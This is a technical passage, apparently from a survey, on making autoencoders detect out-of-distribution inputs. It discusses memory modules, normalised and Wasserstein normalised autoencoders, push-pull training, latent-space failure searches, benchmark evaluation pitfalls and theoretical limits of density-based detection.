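Restricting which codes the decoder can use can also make ID reconstructions worse. Suppose the linear network's ID data lie on the segment from (0,0) to (1,1), and the stored codes are those of the two ends and the midpoint. If the decoder can use only the nearest stored code, it reconstructs (100,100) as (1,1), an error of 140. But it reconstructs the ID input (0.25,0.25) as either (0,0) or (0.5,0.5), an error of 0.35. Letting the decoder mix stored codes removes the ID error, because the code of every point on the segment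 is a mixture of the two end codes. If the ID data formed two separate groups, however, mixing would let the decoder reproduce points in the gap between them.

Published results for MemAE are mixed. In a comparison by Yamaç and colleagues, which treated one class at a time as in-distribution, MemAE had an average AUROC of 95.2% on MNIST and 58.5% on CIFAR-10. A plain autoencoder reached 94.7% and 69.0%. The two networks had different architectures, so the memory may not be the cause of MemAE's lower score on CIFAR-10.

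### Treating the error as an energy

Yoon and colleagues turn the autoencoder into a probability model, the normalised autoencoder. They borrow the Boltzmann distribution from physics, in which a state becomes exponentially less probable as its energy rises, and use the reconstruction error as the energy:

p_θ(x) = exp(−l(x)/T) / Ω, with Ω = ∫ exp(−l(x)/T) dx.

The temperature T sets how quickly probability falls as the error rises. Dividing by Ω makes the probabilities add up to 1, so low errors on OOD inputs take probability away from ID inputs.

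This rules out solutions like the linear network, whose error is zero along an infinite line, making Ω infinite, so the distribution does not exist. If both coordinates must lie between −100 and 100, the distribution exists, but the ID segment covers only 1.4 of the line's 283 units, so about 99.5% of the model's probability lies beyond the ends of the segment.

Training makes the ID data as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log p_θ(x):

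⟨−log p_θ(x)⟩_data = ⟨l(x)⟩_data/T + log Ω.

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss, up to a constant factor. The gradient of the other term is

∇_θ log Ω = (1/Ω) ∫ ∇_θ exp(−l(x)/T) dx = −⟨∇_θ l(x′)⟩_model/T,

where x′ is a sample from the model's own distribution. The full gradient is therefore

(⟨∇_θ l(x)⟩_data − ⟨∇_θ l(x′)⟩_model)/T.

Each training step lowers the reconstruction error on training data and raises it on samples from the model. These samples are mostly inputs that the network reconstructs well, so training strongly raises the error on OOD inputs that the network copies accurately.

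Suppose that only three inputs exist, that training could adjust each error separately, and that T is 1. All the training data are copies of A:

| Input | Current error | Probability under the model | Push on the error, ordinary loss | Push on the error, normalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ID | 0.1 | 0.47 | −1 | −0.53 |
| B, OOD | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0 | +0.47 |
| C, OOD | 2.0 | 0.07 | 0 | +0.07 |

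The ordinary loss does not depend on B's error, even though B scores as normal as A. Training with the normalised loss raises B's error but barely changes C's, because C's is already high.

The pushes cancel when the model's distribution equals the data distribution. At that point,

l(x) = −T log p_data(x) − T log Ω,

so the error rises as the density of the training data falls. This is a different goal from copying every ID input accurately. With T = 1, an ID input a thousand times rarer than another must have an error 6.9 higher, so unusual ID inputs look suspicious by design.

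### Finding the model's samples

The gradient requires samples from p_θ, which nobody can draw directly when inputs have many dimensions. Langevin sampling produces approximate ones by starting from some input and repeating the step

x_{i+1} = x_i − (λ/T)∇_x l(x_i) + σε_i,

where λ is the step size and ε_i is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient term moves the input towards lower error, and the noise lets it escape from shallow dips. With σ = √(2λ) and small steps, the samples approach the distribution p_θ as the number of steps grows.

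Training needs new samples for every batch, so each sampling chain can run for only a few steps, and the result depends heavily on where the chain starts. Yoon and colleagues compared several choices of starting point on two-dimensional data drawn from eight Gaussian clusters. When the chains started at training points, the samples stayed near those points and never reached a false peak of probability in the middle of the clusters, so training left that peak in place.

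Starting each chain where the previous batch's chain had ended made the chains bunch together and the estimated density swing back and forth. Restarting some of the chains from random noise gave good samples but an inaccurate density.

They look for low-error inputs among the decoder's outputs, because an input with a low error must lie close to its own reconstruction, which is a decoder output. They first run a Langevin chain on the latent code z, using the reconstruction error of the decoded point, l(D(z)), as the energy. They then decode the result and continue the chain in input space. In the eight-cluster test, this recovered the density well. Bouman and Heskes recommend a similar search for checking a finished detector. Here the search runs during training, and training raises the error of the inputs it finds.

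### Divergence and collapse

The CMS Collaboration tried the normalised autoencoder on its top-quark jets, where an ordinary autoencoder's AUROC for semivisible jets had fallen to about 50%. Its report, *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, describes two ways the training went wrong.

The collaboration's loss was the average error on training data minus the average error on model samples. Once the error on training data could fall no further, training could still reduce the loss by raising the error on the samples without limit. After about 275 passes through the data, both errors rose sharply. Large errors have steep gradients, so the Langevin steps became huge and moved the samples to the edges of the allowed space.

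The collaboration then replaced u with log cosh(u), which is zero when the two averages are equal and positive otherwise. This prevented the divergence. The AUROC rose to a plateau but began to fall after about 4,000 passes, even though u stayed close to zero. The low-error region had spread beyond the ID data, and the samples had spread with it.

The new loss could not correct this because, with the samples held fixed, its gradient is the old gradient multiplied by tanh(u), the derivative of log cosh(u). That gradient is zero whenever the two average errors are equal, even if the samples and the training data lie in different places. The collaboration found no combination of the two averages that showed when to stop training. Stopping at the highest AUROC would have required examples of the jets the collaboration was trying to discover.

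### Comparing positions instead of errors

To fix this, the collaboration compares where the samples lie with where the data lie, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance needed to move one set of points onto the other. Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1, the model samples are 0 and 5, and all four have an error of 0.2. Then u is zero, but the Wasserstein distance is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, because the matching with the smallest total distance leaves 0 where it is and moves 5 to 1.

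This distance, which can be calculated without OOD jets, rose sharply as the AUROC began to fall in the run that collapsed. The collaboration first used the rise as a signal to stop training. It then used the distance itself as the loss, which gives the Wasserstein normalised autoencoder. The work appeared as a preprint in 2025 and later in a journal.

The network's weights affect the distance between the samples and the data indirectly, by determining the slope of the reconstruction error that each Langevin step follows. Training differentiates through the whole chain of steps and changes the errors so that the next samples end up closer to the data. If an area of low error outside the data attracts samples, removing it shortens the distance.

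Adding the same constant to every error would not change the slopes, so it would not change the samples either. The loss therefore requires only that ID errors be lower than the errors around them, even if they are not small. This is enough for ranking inputs, but accurate reconstruction is no longer a training goal.

### The semivisible-jet experiment

The collaboration trained the network, which had only 534 adjustable weights, on 70% of a data set of 47,000 simulated top-quark jets. It tested the network on a grid of hypothetical signals that differed in the mass of the particle that produces the jets and in the share of dark-sector particles that stay invisible. The signals the collaboration followed during training included ones with invisible shares of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%.

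Training no longer diverged or collapsed, and the AUROC peaked where the Wasserstein distance was lowest. Across the grid, *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* reports AUROCs at least as high as those of the earlier normalised autoencoders. Retraining from different random weights gave an uncertainty of less than two percentage points. The method also worked in reverse, detecting top-quark jets after training on semivisible jets.

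The collaboration chose the sampler's settings by maximising the AUROC for semivisible against top-quark jets, which qualifies the claim that the method is fully independent of the signal. It rejected settings that gave higher AUROCs but produced samples that matched the training data poorly. This limits the bias, but someone with no OOD examples would have to choose the settings another way. The choice matters because the temperature determines how strongly an input's probability depends on its error. At the chosen temperature of 0.063, an input whose error is 0.1 higher than another's is only a fifth as probable, whereas at a temperature of 1 the two would be almost equally probable.

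Calculating the distance also slows training. It took about 90% of the training time for batches of 4,096 jets, and training can take up to ten times as long as with the earlier method. Once trained, the detector takes no more computation to run than an ordinary autoencoder.

A harder obstacle is the number of input dimensions, d. The distance between a random sample of n points and the distribution it came from can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). Halving that distance can take 2⁸ = 256 times as many points with eight features, and 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The collaboration suggests averaging the distance over one-dimensional projections instead, but did not test this. The experiment therefore supports the method only for small sets of features.

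### Pushing and pulling

In a preprint from September 2026, Yamaç and colleagues avoid sampling from the model by making their own negative examples. They take an ID input s and perturb it to get s̃, which lies at distance δ from s. The network reconstructs s̃ as ŝ, and the push-pull loss is

‖ŝ − s‖ + max(0, αδ − ‖ŝ − s̃‖).

The first term of the loss pulls the reconstruction towards the clean input. The second pushes the reconstruction away from the perturbed input until the two are αδ apart, where α sets the size of the margin. Training combines this loss with the ordinary reconstruction error on clean inputs.

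Suppose that s is (1,1) and s̃ is (3,3), so δ is 2.83. The linear network returns (3,3) unchanged. With α = 1, this adds 2.83 to the loss for failing to return to (1,1) and another 2.83 for staying at (3,3). Returning (1,1) would add nothing. A linear network cannot map (3,3) to (1,1) while also copying (0,0) and (1,1), but a nonlinear one can.

Setting α to 0 removes the push and leaves a denoising autoencoder, which learns to recover clean inputs from perturbed ones. This makes it possible to see what the push adds. With one class at a time as ID, the average AUROCs were:

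| Data | Ordinary training | Pull only (α = 0) | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.0% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 68.5% |

On MNIST, the pull provides most of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of it appears when the margin rises from 1 to 2.

This is a problem for the theory because a margin above 1 no longer makes the clean input the only best output. With α = 2 in the example, returning (1,1) gives a loss of 2.83, all from the push. Returning (−1,−1), which is not an ID input, gives the same loss, all from the pull. No output can have a lower loss, by the triangle inequality.

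Yamaç and colleagues point out that real ID data lie near, but not exactly on, the ideal learned range, which allows a margin somewhat above 1. But for the push term to reach zero at α = 2, the clean input would have to be at least as far from that range as the perturbation moved it. It seems more likely that the term never reaches zero and steadily pushes away from the perturbed input. This would also explain why results level off, since the term's gradient no longer depends on α once the term is active for nearly every training pair. On a set of heart recordings, margins of 3, 4, 5 and 6 gave identical scores.

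### A guarantee for sampled perturbations only

If the push term for a perturbed input is at most ε, the formula implies that

‖s̃ − ŝ‖ ≥ αδ − ε.

The left side is the reconstruction error on s̃, so the network provably fails to copy the perturbations it trained on. The guarantee does not extend to inputs unlike any of these perturbations. For example, if every perturbation moves a point on the ID segment by at most half a unit, the guarantee does not apply to (100,100).

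The perturbation must also move inputs outside the ID data. If it moves (0.2, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5), which is also ID, the loss penalises the network for copying (0.5, 0.5) while the ordinary reconstruction term rewards it for doing so.

Whoever designs the perturbations has to guess which changes will move an input outside the ID data. For MNIST, Yamaç and colleagues cut patches out of a digit, rotated them and pasted them back. For CIFAR-10, their changes included shuffling parts of the image and swapping its colour channels. For the heart recordings, they shuffled a fifth of the feature values.

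### A second autoencoder for the codes

Some OOD inputs are hard to reach by changing pixels. A network trained on 4s, 5s and 7s may also reproduce combinations of their features (join blindness), and cutting up a 4 may never produce such a combination. Nested manifold carving therefore perturbs the latent codes instead. Yamaç and colleagues train a first autoencoder, freeze it, and train a second one on its codes with the push-pull loss. The first decoder then turns the corrected code back into an image. Perturbing a code changes the image in ways that the first decoder can produce, and its unwanted outputs are among the images reached this way.

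For the network trained on 4s, 5s and 7s, they measured the AUROC of the image error after each stage. Sparsity is a penalty on active latent numbers, and masking hides parts of the training images:

| Training | After the first autoencoder | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Pull only | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Push-pull | 89.7% | 90.9% |
| Push-pull and sparsity | 90.3% | 92.8% |
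| Push-pull, sparsity and masking | 89.9% | 92.9% |

The full method reached 92.9%, compared with 86.6% for a reproduction of Bouman and Heskes's network, although 2.7 points of that gain came from using more latent numbers. Push-pull alone hardly helped the first autoencoder. It helped mainly in the second stage and in combination with sparsity.

That combination was not always the best. When 1, 3 and 7 were OOD and the other digits were ID, the second stage raised the AUROC of push-pull training from 72.2% to 81.6%, but with sparsity the AUROC reached only 78.2%. When 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 were ID, the second stage barely changed the AUROC, from 92.1% to 92.2%. Yamaç and colleagues suggest that the second stage helps when the first leaves many OOD digits unresolved, and in these tests the 1s were the main example.

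### What each stage catches

In the 4-5-7 network, the first autoencoder reconstructs an 8 as something closer to a 5, which leaves a large image error. The code it passes on already resembles that of a 5, so the second autoencoder changes it little. The change in the code alone detected only 0.6% of the 8s.

By contrast, the first autoencoder reproduces a 1 almost unchanged, and the second autoencoder often turns it into something like a 7. Only the change in the code detected 48.1% of the 1s, so a detector that used only image error would have missed about four in five of the detected 1s.

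This diagnostic combined two scores, whereas the 92.9% comes from the final image error alone. A thin 1 and a thin 7 share many pixels, so even clearly changing one into the other may produce only a small image error. Adding the change in the code to the score could improve detection further, but Yamaç and colleagues did not report an AUROC for such a combination.

In all 16 push-pull configurations tested, the second stage moved OOD codes closer to the ID digits. With no sparsity or masking, the median distance from OOD codes to the nearest class centre fell by 12.4%. This shift is desirable for reconstruction, which should replace an unfamiliar input with a familiar one. But it makes the corrected codes less useful for measuring latent distance, so a latent score should use the code from before the correction.

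### Results on photographs

With each CIFAR-10 class used in turn as the ID data, the two-stage method averaged 71.73%, while the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 69.6%. The second autoencoder contributed only 0.4 points of the two-stage method's average. Yamaç and colleagues also used validation images that included OOD ones to decide when to stop training.

An AUROC of 72% is still low, and on CIFAR-100 the method averaged only 68.9%, while two older methods that learn to recognise image transformations or restore missing attributes reached about 79%. The score still measures pixel differences, and two photographs of different subjects can have similar pixel values.

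The improvement was much larger in the earlier tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater photographs, where the average AUROCs were:

| Type of image (number of tests) | Plain autoencoder | Push-pull | Push-pull with second autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (1) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Blur (7) | 56.8% | 88.9% | 90.3% |
| Rain (5) | 44.0% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Underwater (3) | 29.5% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
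| All (16) | 50.4% | 92.9% | 94.1% |

The constraint made clean video frames harder to copy. Their reconstruction quality fell from 63.0 dB with the plain autoencoder to 43.1 dB with the two-stage one, which means about a hundred times the squared error. This did little harm, because the error on the most blurred frames was another 13 times higher. Strong blur therefore raised the score, whereas it had lowered the variational autoencoder's score. For the mildest blur, however, the two-stage method's AUROC was 60.0%, below the plain autoencoder's 72.7%.

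Of the degradations that Yamaç and colleagues call unseen, only rain and underwater scenes were entirely absent from training. The training perturbations included artificial blur, noise, reduced resolution and JPEG compression. The noise test therefore used a kind of damage already seen in training, and the blur tests measured whether training on artificial blur prepares a network for realistic motion blur.

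Another weakness of the rain and underwater tests is that they compare damaged images with clean crops from a separate collection of very high-resolution photographs, so a detector can score well by recognising the collection. The reconstruction figures suggest that this matters. The two-stage network reconstructed those clean crops at about 43.5 dB, one set of rainy photographs at 38.3 dB, and clean frames from GoPro videos at only 34.5 dB. On average, the detector therefore rated undamaged GoPro frames as less normal than those rainy photographs.

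### What each method assumes about unseen inputs

All four methods train without real OOD examples, and each replaces them with an assumption:

| Method | How training limits OOD copying | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory module | Decodes mixtures of stored ID codes | Such mixtures cannot reproduce OOD inputs |
| Normalised autoencoder | Raises the error on model samples | The sampler reaches low-error OOD regions, and OOD inputs are rare in the training distribution |
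| Wasserstein version | Moves model samples towards the data | The same, and distance is measurable from a limited batch |
| Push-pull, with or without a second autoencoder | Rejects perturbed inputs or codes | Perturbations lead out of the ID data in the directions where OOD inputs lie |

The normalised autoencoders use a sampler to search for the network's mistakes. They could find a low-error region far from the data that nobody had thought of, such as the one around (100,100), but a short chain may miss it. Push-pull training needs no sampler and has worked on full-size photographs, but it covers only the changes its designer chose. Yamaç and colleagues did not include either normalised autoencoder in their comparisons, so there is no direct evidence of which approach works better on the same data.

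Both approaches also depend on clean training data. If semivisible jets contaminated the training set, a normalised autoencoder would learn to give them some probability. The CMS Collaboration suggested repeatedly discarding the training examples with the highest errors, but left this for future work. The procedure would also discard rare in-distribution examples, which have high errors in a normalised autoencoder even when training succeeds.

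Training still cannot make an autoencoder detect OOD inputs that fall where ID data are common. In Batson and colleagues' Higgs example, a perfectly trained normalised autoencoder gives each event an error that depends only on the background density at that point, so a Higgs event gets the same score as a background event with the same momenta.

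## Can the preconditions be checked without out-of-distribution data?

ID data can test Zhou's decoder precondition but not the latent precondition.

Every code in S_ID comes from some ID input, so if the network reconstructs every ID input to within ε, the decoder's output for every code in S_ID lies within ε of the ID data. Held-out ID inputs can test statistically whether the network reconstructs ID inputs this accurately. If none of 10,000 held-out inputs has an error above ε, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.03% of all ID inputs do. The network may still reconstruct rarer ID inputs badly.

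The latent precondition depends on where the codes of OOD inputs fall, and ID inputs contain no information about that. For example, the linear network that projects every input onto the line y = x can be clipped so that its encoder limits the code to the range from 0 to 1.41. On the ID segment, the original and clipped networks produce the same codes and the same perfect reconstructions, so no test on ID inputs can tell them apart. But on (100,100), the original has an error of 0 and the clipped version has an error of 140.

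### A threshold fixes only the false alarms

A threshold at the 95th percentile of held-out ID errors will flag about 5% of new ID inputs if they come from the same distribution. If such a detector receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD, it will raise about 495 false alarms on the 9,900 ID inputs. It may catch anywhere from 0 to 100 of the OOD inputs, so at most about 17% of its alarms will be correct.

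You can't tell from the number of alarms how many OOD inputs the detector missed. If all 10,000 inputs were ID, it would raise about 500 alarms, give or take 22. If 100 of them were OOD, the expected total would be 595 if the detector caught them all and 495 if it caught none. A total of 595 would be unusually high, but 495 is well within the normal range for a stream with no OOD inputs.

The range is wide in practice too. Yamaç and colleagues built a two-score detector for the digits 4, 5 and 7. With thresholds set for a joint false-alarm rate of about 5%, it flagged 98% of the 2s but only 13% of the 9s. It would therefore catch about 98 of the 100 OOD inputs if they were all 2s and about 13 if they were all 9s, with the same number of false alarms.

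Even the false-alarm rate has to be estimated carefully. Yamaç and colleagues set their thresholds on 435 held-out ID images, and a 5% rate estimated from that many images has a standard error of about one percentage point. They also had to put each threshold at about the 97th percentile, because two 5% tests together would have flagged more than 5% of ID images. The overall rate also doesn't show differences between ID classes. The detector flagged 3.8% of the 4s, 5.0% of the 7s and 8.3% of the 5s.

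Some detectors have no fixed threshold and flag the inputs with the highest errors in each batch. In *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation*, Tran, Nguyen and Vo (2025) study an autoencoder that flags the 5% of hospital records with the highest errors. This rule flags some records even if every patient is healthy, so they test each flagged record against the average of the unflagged ones. An ordinary p-value is too small because each flagged record was selected for its high error. Their p-value corrects for this by considering only data sets in which the detector would have flagged the same records. In two experiments with a target false-positive rate of 5%, ordinary p-values gave rates of 45% and 70%, while theirs gave 5.0% and 5.2%.

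This guarantee holds if the noise is Gaussian with a covariance that is known or can be estimated from separate data. But it covers only flagged inputs. An input like (100,100) has an error of zero, so it never gets a p-value. Tran and colleagues aim to keep misses low but do not guarantee it. A small p-value also means only that a record differs from the average unflagged record. If the ID data were 4s, 5s and 7s, an ordinary 4 would differ from that average too.

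### Searching the latent space for failures

To tell the clipped network from the original, someone has to run both on inputs outside the ID data. The difficulty is choosing which inputs to try. Bouman and Heskes let the decoder generate them, which is how they found their synthesised digits. A general version of their search has five steps:

1. Choose a region of latent space that extends well beyond the training codes.
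2. Pick a code z in that region and decode it into a candidate input, a = D(z).
3. Encode and decode a again, and record its error, ‖a − D(E(a))‖.
4. Measure the distance from a to the nearest training input.
5. Keep the candidates that have an error below the alarm threshold and lie far from the training data, and have a person inspect them.

In the linear network, the code 141.4 decodes to (100,100), so the search finds that failure. The clipped version has a large error on the same candidate, so the detector would flag it.

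The person in step 5 has to decide whether a candidate is really OOD, which the slanted 1s that Bouman and Heskes found were not. Decoding the codes of some held-out ID inputs and scoring the results in the same way also helps. Decoder outputs often have lower errors than real inputs, so a candidate's low error means more if it is also low compared with the errors of these decoded outputs.

With two latent numbers, a grid of 100 values per number has 10,000 points, which is easy to search, but with nine it has 10¹⁸. For larger latent spaces, Bouman and Heskes suggest projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the candidate in the direction that lowers its error and returns it to the permitted region whenever it leaves. This region has to exclude candidates within some distance δ of the training data, because the search would otherwise often end at an ordinary ID image, which also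 has a low error.

### What the search misses

Failing to find a low-error area is weak evidence that none exists, because the search covers only the chosen region and gradient descent can get stuck before reaching one.

The search also tries only inputs that the decoder can produce, while the detector accepts inputs near them as well. With a threshold of 0.1, the linear network accepts (100, 100.1), which has an error of 0.07 but is not the output for any code. The search would still expose the problem here, because the neighbouring point (100, 100) has a low error too. This is not guaranteed for a nonlinear network. Suppose a network can magnify the difference between two inputs up to 20 times. If an OOD input has an error of 0.05, its reconstruction is only 0.05 away, but that reconstruction may itself have an error of up to 20 × 0.05 = 1. The search would then reject the reconstruction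 for its large error, even though the detector accepts the original input.

The search can also miss out-of-distribution inputs because it requires candidates to lie far from the training data. The 9s that Yamaç and colleagues' detector missed are close to in-distribution digits in pixel distance. A search with a large δ skips such images, and one with a small δ returns mostly ordinary 4s.

The search also doesn't measure how often failures will occur, because a low-error image it finds may be one that no camera will ever record. When the autoencoder reconstructs classifier features, the search may even return a feature vector that no image can produce.

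### One recipe, many detectors

The low-error areas that Bouman and Heskes found varied with the ID digits, the random seed and even the training epoch (a pass through the data). Anyone who retrains the network, or trains it for one more epoch, therefore has to search for them again.

The two-score digit detector's detection rate varied between training runs. Over 12 runs, it flagged 60% of the 1s on average, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. It flagged an average of 3.8% of the 4s, which were ID, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 points. Calibration keeps the false-alarm rate roughly constant from run to run, but not the detection rate. A user's single trained network may therefore perform much better or worse than a published average over many seeds.

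### Checkpoints chosen with anomalies

If detection changes from epoch to epoch, someone has to choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). In their one-class benchmarks, Yamaç and colleagues trained only on ID data but chose the checkpoint with a validation set that also contained labelled anomalies. They followed the protocol of an earlier method, TOLL. They scored the network on the validation set every 20 training steps and reported the test score of the checkpoint with the best validation score.

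For MNIST, the validation set had 10,000 images of all ten digits. With one digit as ID, roughly nine in ten of these images were anomalies, drawn from the same nine digits as the anomalies in the test. The test images were separate, so the reported scores do not just reflect choices that happened to suit those particular images. But Yamaç and colleagues used thousands of examples of the same kinds of OOD input to choose when to stop, and they also chose the size of the push-pull margin on validation data.

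These results are "unsupervised" only in that no anomaly entered the training loss. They indicate what the method can reach when labelled OOD examples guide the choice of checkpoint and margin. A user with only ID data should expect worse detection, by an amount that depends on how strongly detection varies during training. For example, choosing the best checkpoint would have hidden the late decline in detection by the CMS Collaboration's ordinary autoencoder. For a normalised autoencoder, the Wasserstein distance can be used instead to decide when to stop training.

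Comparisons within the paper are fairer, because all three autoencoder variants had the same kind of help, though not the same amount. The first trained for 2,000 steps, which gives 100 checkpoints to choose from, and the second trained for 6,000, which gives 300.

The heart-recording benchmark's small size is a further problem. Yamaç and colleagues flagged the 15% of test records with the highest scores and computed the F1 score. Averaged over ten seeds, it was 60.8% for ordinary training, 67.7% with push-pull and 70.8% with the second autoencoder. Those averages would fit a test set with 13 anomalies and 13 flagged records, with an average of 7.9, 8.8 and 9.2 records flagged correctly. If so, the second autoencoder found about 0.4 more anomalies per run than push-pull.

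### Easy test sets

An OOD test set can make a detector look better than it is if the test images differ from the ID images in some trivial way, such as the black borders around the cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN images. An autoencoder can fail to reproduce a border regardless of the picture inside it.

The resized versions of these sets need the same scrutiny, because shrinking an image can leave traces, such as jagged edges, that a detector might respond to. One way to check is to use the same software to shrink large photographs of the ID categories, such as cars and ships. If the detector flags these as often as the OOD images, it is detecting the resizing. Without this control, a high AUROC on the resized sets doesn't show that the detector detects unfamiliar content.

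### Autoencoders in OOD-RL-Bench

OOD-RL-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, allows a comparison with other kinds of detector. It uses LunarLander, a simulation in which a trained agent has to land a spacecraft. Eight numbers describe the spacecraft's state, including its position, speed and tilt. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights and tested them on 20 flights for each of nine faults, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control. Each fault began a third of the way through the flight.

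Many scores drift during a normal flight, so a detector can seem to notice a fault when it has only noticed that time has passed. One method, which measures how fast similar trajectories move apart, had an average AUROC of 90% when Mittag and colleagues compared scores from before and after the fault. They therefore compared each score after the fault with the score at the same moment of a fault-free flight, and that method's AUROC fell to 54%. The averages over the nine faults were:

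| Detector | AUROC | Normal scores flagged when 95% of faulty ones are caught | Steps until first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the next state | 87.4% | 37.8% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 83.9% | 38.4% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 73.0% | 60.9% | 163 |
| Disagreement between models | 72.0% | 64.2% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 70.5% | 66.8% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.9% | 74.3% | 109 |
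| Divergence of trajectories | 53.9% | 74.2% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 49.5% | 80.6% | 146 |

The autoencoder ranked fifth of the eight detectors and was not the best for any fault. The middle column gives FPR95 with OOD as the positive class, so an uninformative detector gets about 95%. Across the nine faults, the same autoencoder, fitted to the same normal flights, ranged from a nearly perfect 3% to 95%.

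Some faults don't make any single state unusual. To simulate a delayed sensor, Mittag and colleagues replaced each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed reading is a genuine state from a normal flight, so looking at one state at a time gives no basis for flagging it. The best detector for this fault also used the agent's actions, but its AUROC was only 70%.

Detection also depends on the severity of the fault. When Mittag and colleagues increased the severity of one fault from 0.1 to 0.8 on their scale, the AUROC of the detector that predicts the next state rose from 61% to 93%. This detector ranked inputs best overall but was the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal flights. For one fault, it never raised an alarm.

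The benchmark covers one simulated task and one trained agent, and Mittag and colleagues treat the ranking as a worked example of their framework. The ranking is weak evidence of how autoencoders compare on images, but it is a reason to try simpler methods first when the input is a few sensor readings.

### The limits in theory

Guaranteeing detection requires an assumption about OOD inputs, however well the detector is engineered. Any fixed detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs will miss every OOD input if they all fall in the region it accepts. A guarantee therefore has to exclude some OOD distributions.

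Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study this problem using the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In this theory, OOD detection is learnable if a learner with enough examples will, with high probability, come close to the best detector available to it. They find a condition that OOD detection must meet to be learnable, and use it to prove that learning is impossible in several settings. The basic obstacle is that two situations can have the same ID data but different OOD data. The learner then gets the same examples in both and has to choose the same detector, even when the best detectors differ. Fang and colleagues add that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

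*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion by relaxing the goal from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is large enough for every distribution under consideration, while non-uniform learnability lets the necessary sample size depend on the distribution. In several cases, OOD detection is non-uniformly learnable even though it is not uniformly learnable.

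Suppose that ID inputs cover the segment from (0,0) to (1,1) evenly except for one gap, where all the OOD inputs lie. A hundred ID examples will usually reveal a gap 0.1 wide, but a gap of 0.001 takes more than 13,000. No fixed number of examples is enough for every gap, although any particular gap can be found with enough of them. Someone who doesn't know the width of the gap therefore can't tell whether they have collected enough data. These results also concern what some learning algorithm could achieve, so they don't guarantee that any particular autoencoder will work.

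Even unlimited ID data would not make low density a reliable sign of an OOD input. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, consider a model that knows the ID density exactly. An invertible map f can describe the same inputs in different coordinates without losing any information. Le Lan and Dinh argue that the correct classification of an input as normal or anomalous should not change when its description does. But the density does change, by the standard formula

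p_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J_f(x)|,

where the determinant of J_f, the matrix of f's partial derivatives, measures how much f stretches volume around x. Le Lan and Dinh use this formula to build cases in which density-based detection goes wrong.

*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) studies the same problem with two-dimensional data. The ID inputs ("background" in the paper) follow a Gaussian centred at 0 in each coordinate, and the OOD inputs ("signal") follow one centred at 1, both with variance 1. Ranking these inputs by the exact ID density gives an AUROC of 70%. Replacing each coordinate with its percentile among ID inputs, written as a number between 0 and 1, makes the ID density 1 everywhere, so all inputs tie and the AUROC falls to 50%. Taking the square root of each percentile then makes the ID density highest where the OOD inputs concentrate, which pushes the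 AUROC below 50%.

The likelihood ratio, p_ood(x)/p_id(x), gives an AUROC of 84% in all three descriptions because the stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels. Calculating the ratio requires the OOD density. Ranking by low ID density alone amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly in whatever coordinates the user chose. Le Lan and Dinh therefore conclude that this use of likelihoods relies on "strong and implicit hypotheses", which they want users to state explicitly.

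An autoencoder's latent density has the same weakness, because the reconstruction loss leaves the latent coordinates largely undetermined. Pidhorskyi and colleagues correct for this in their density, but it still depends on how the inputs are represented, for example as pixel brightness or its logarithm.
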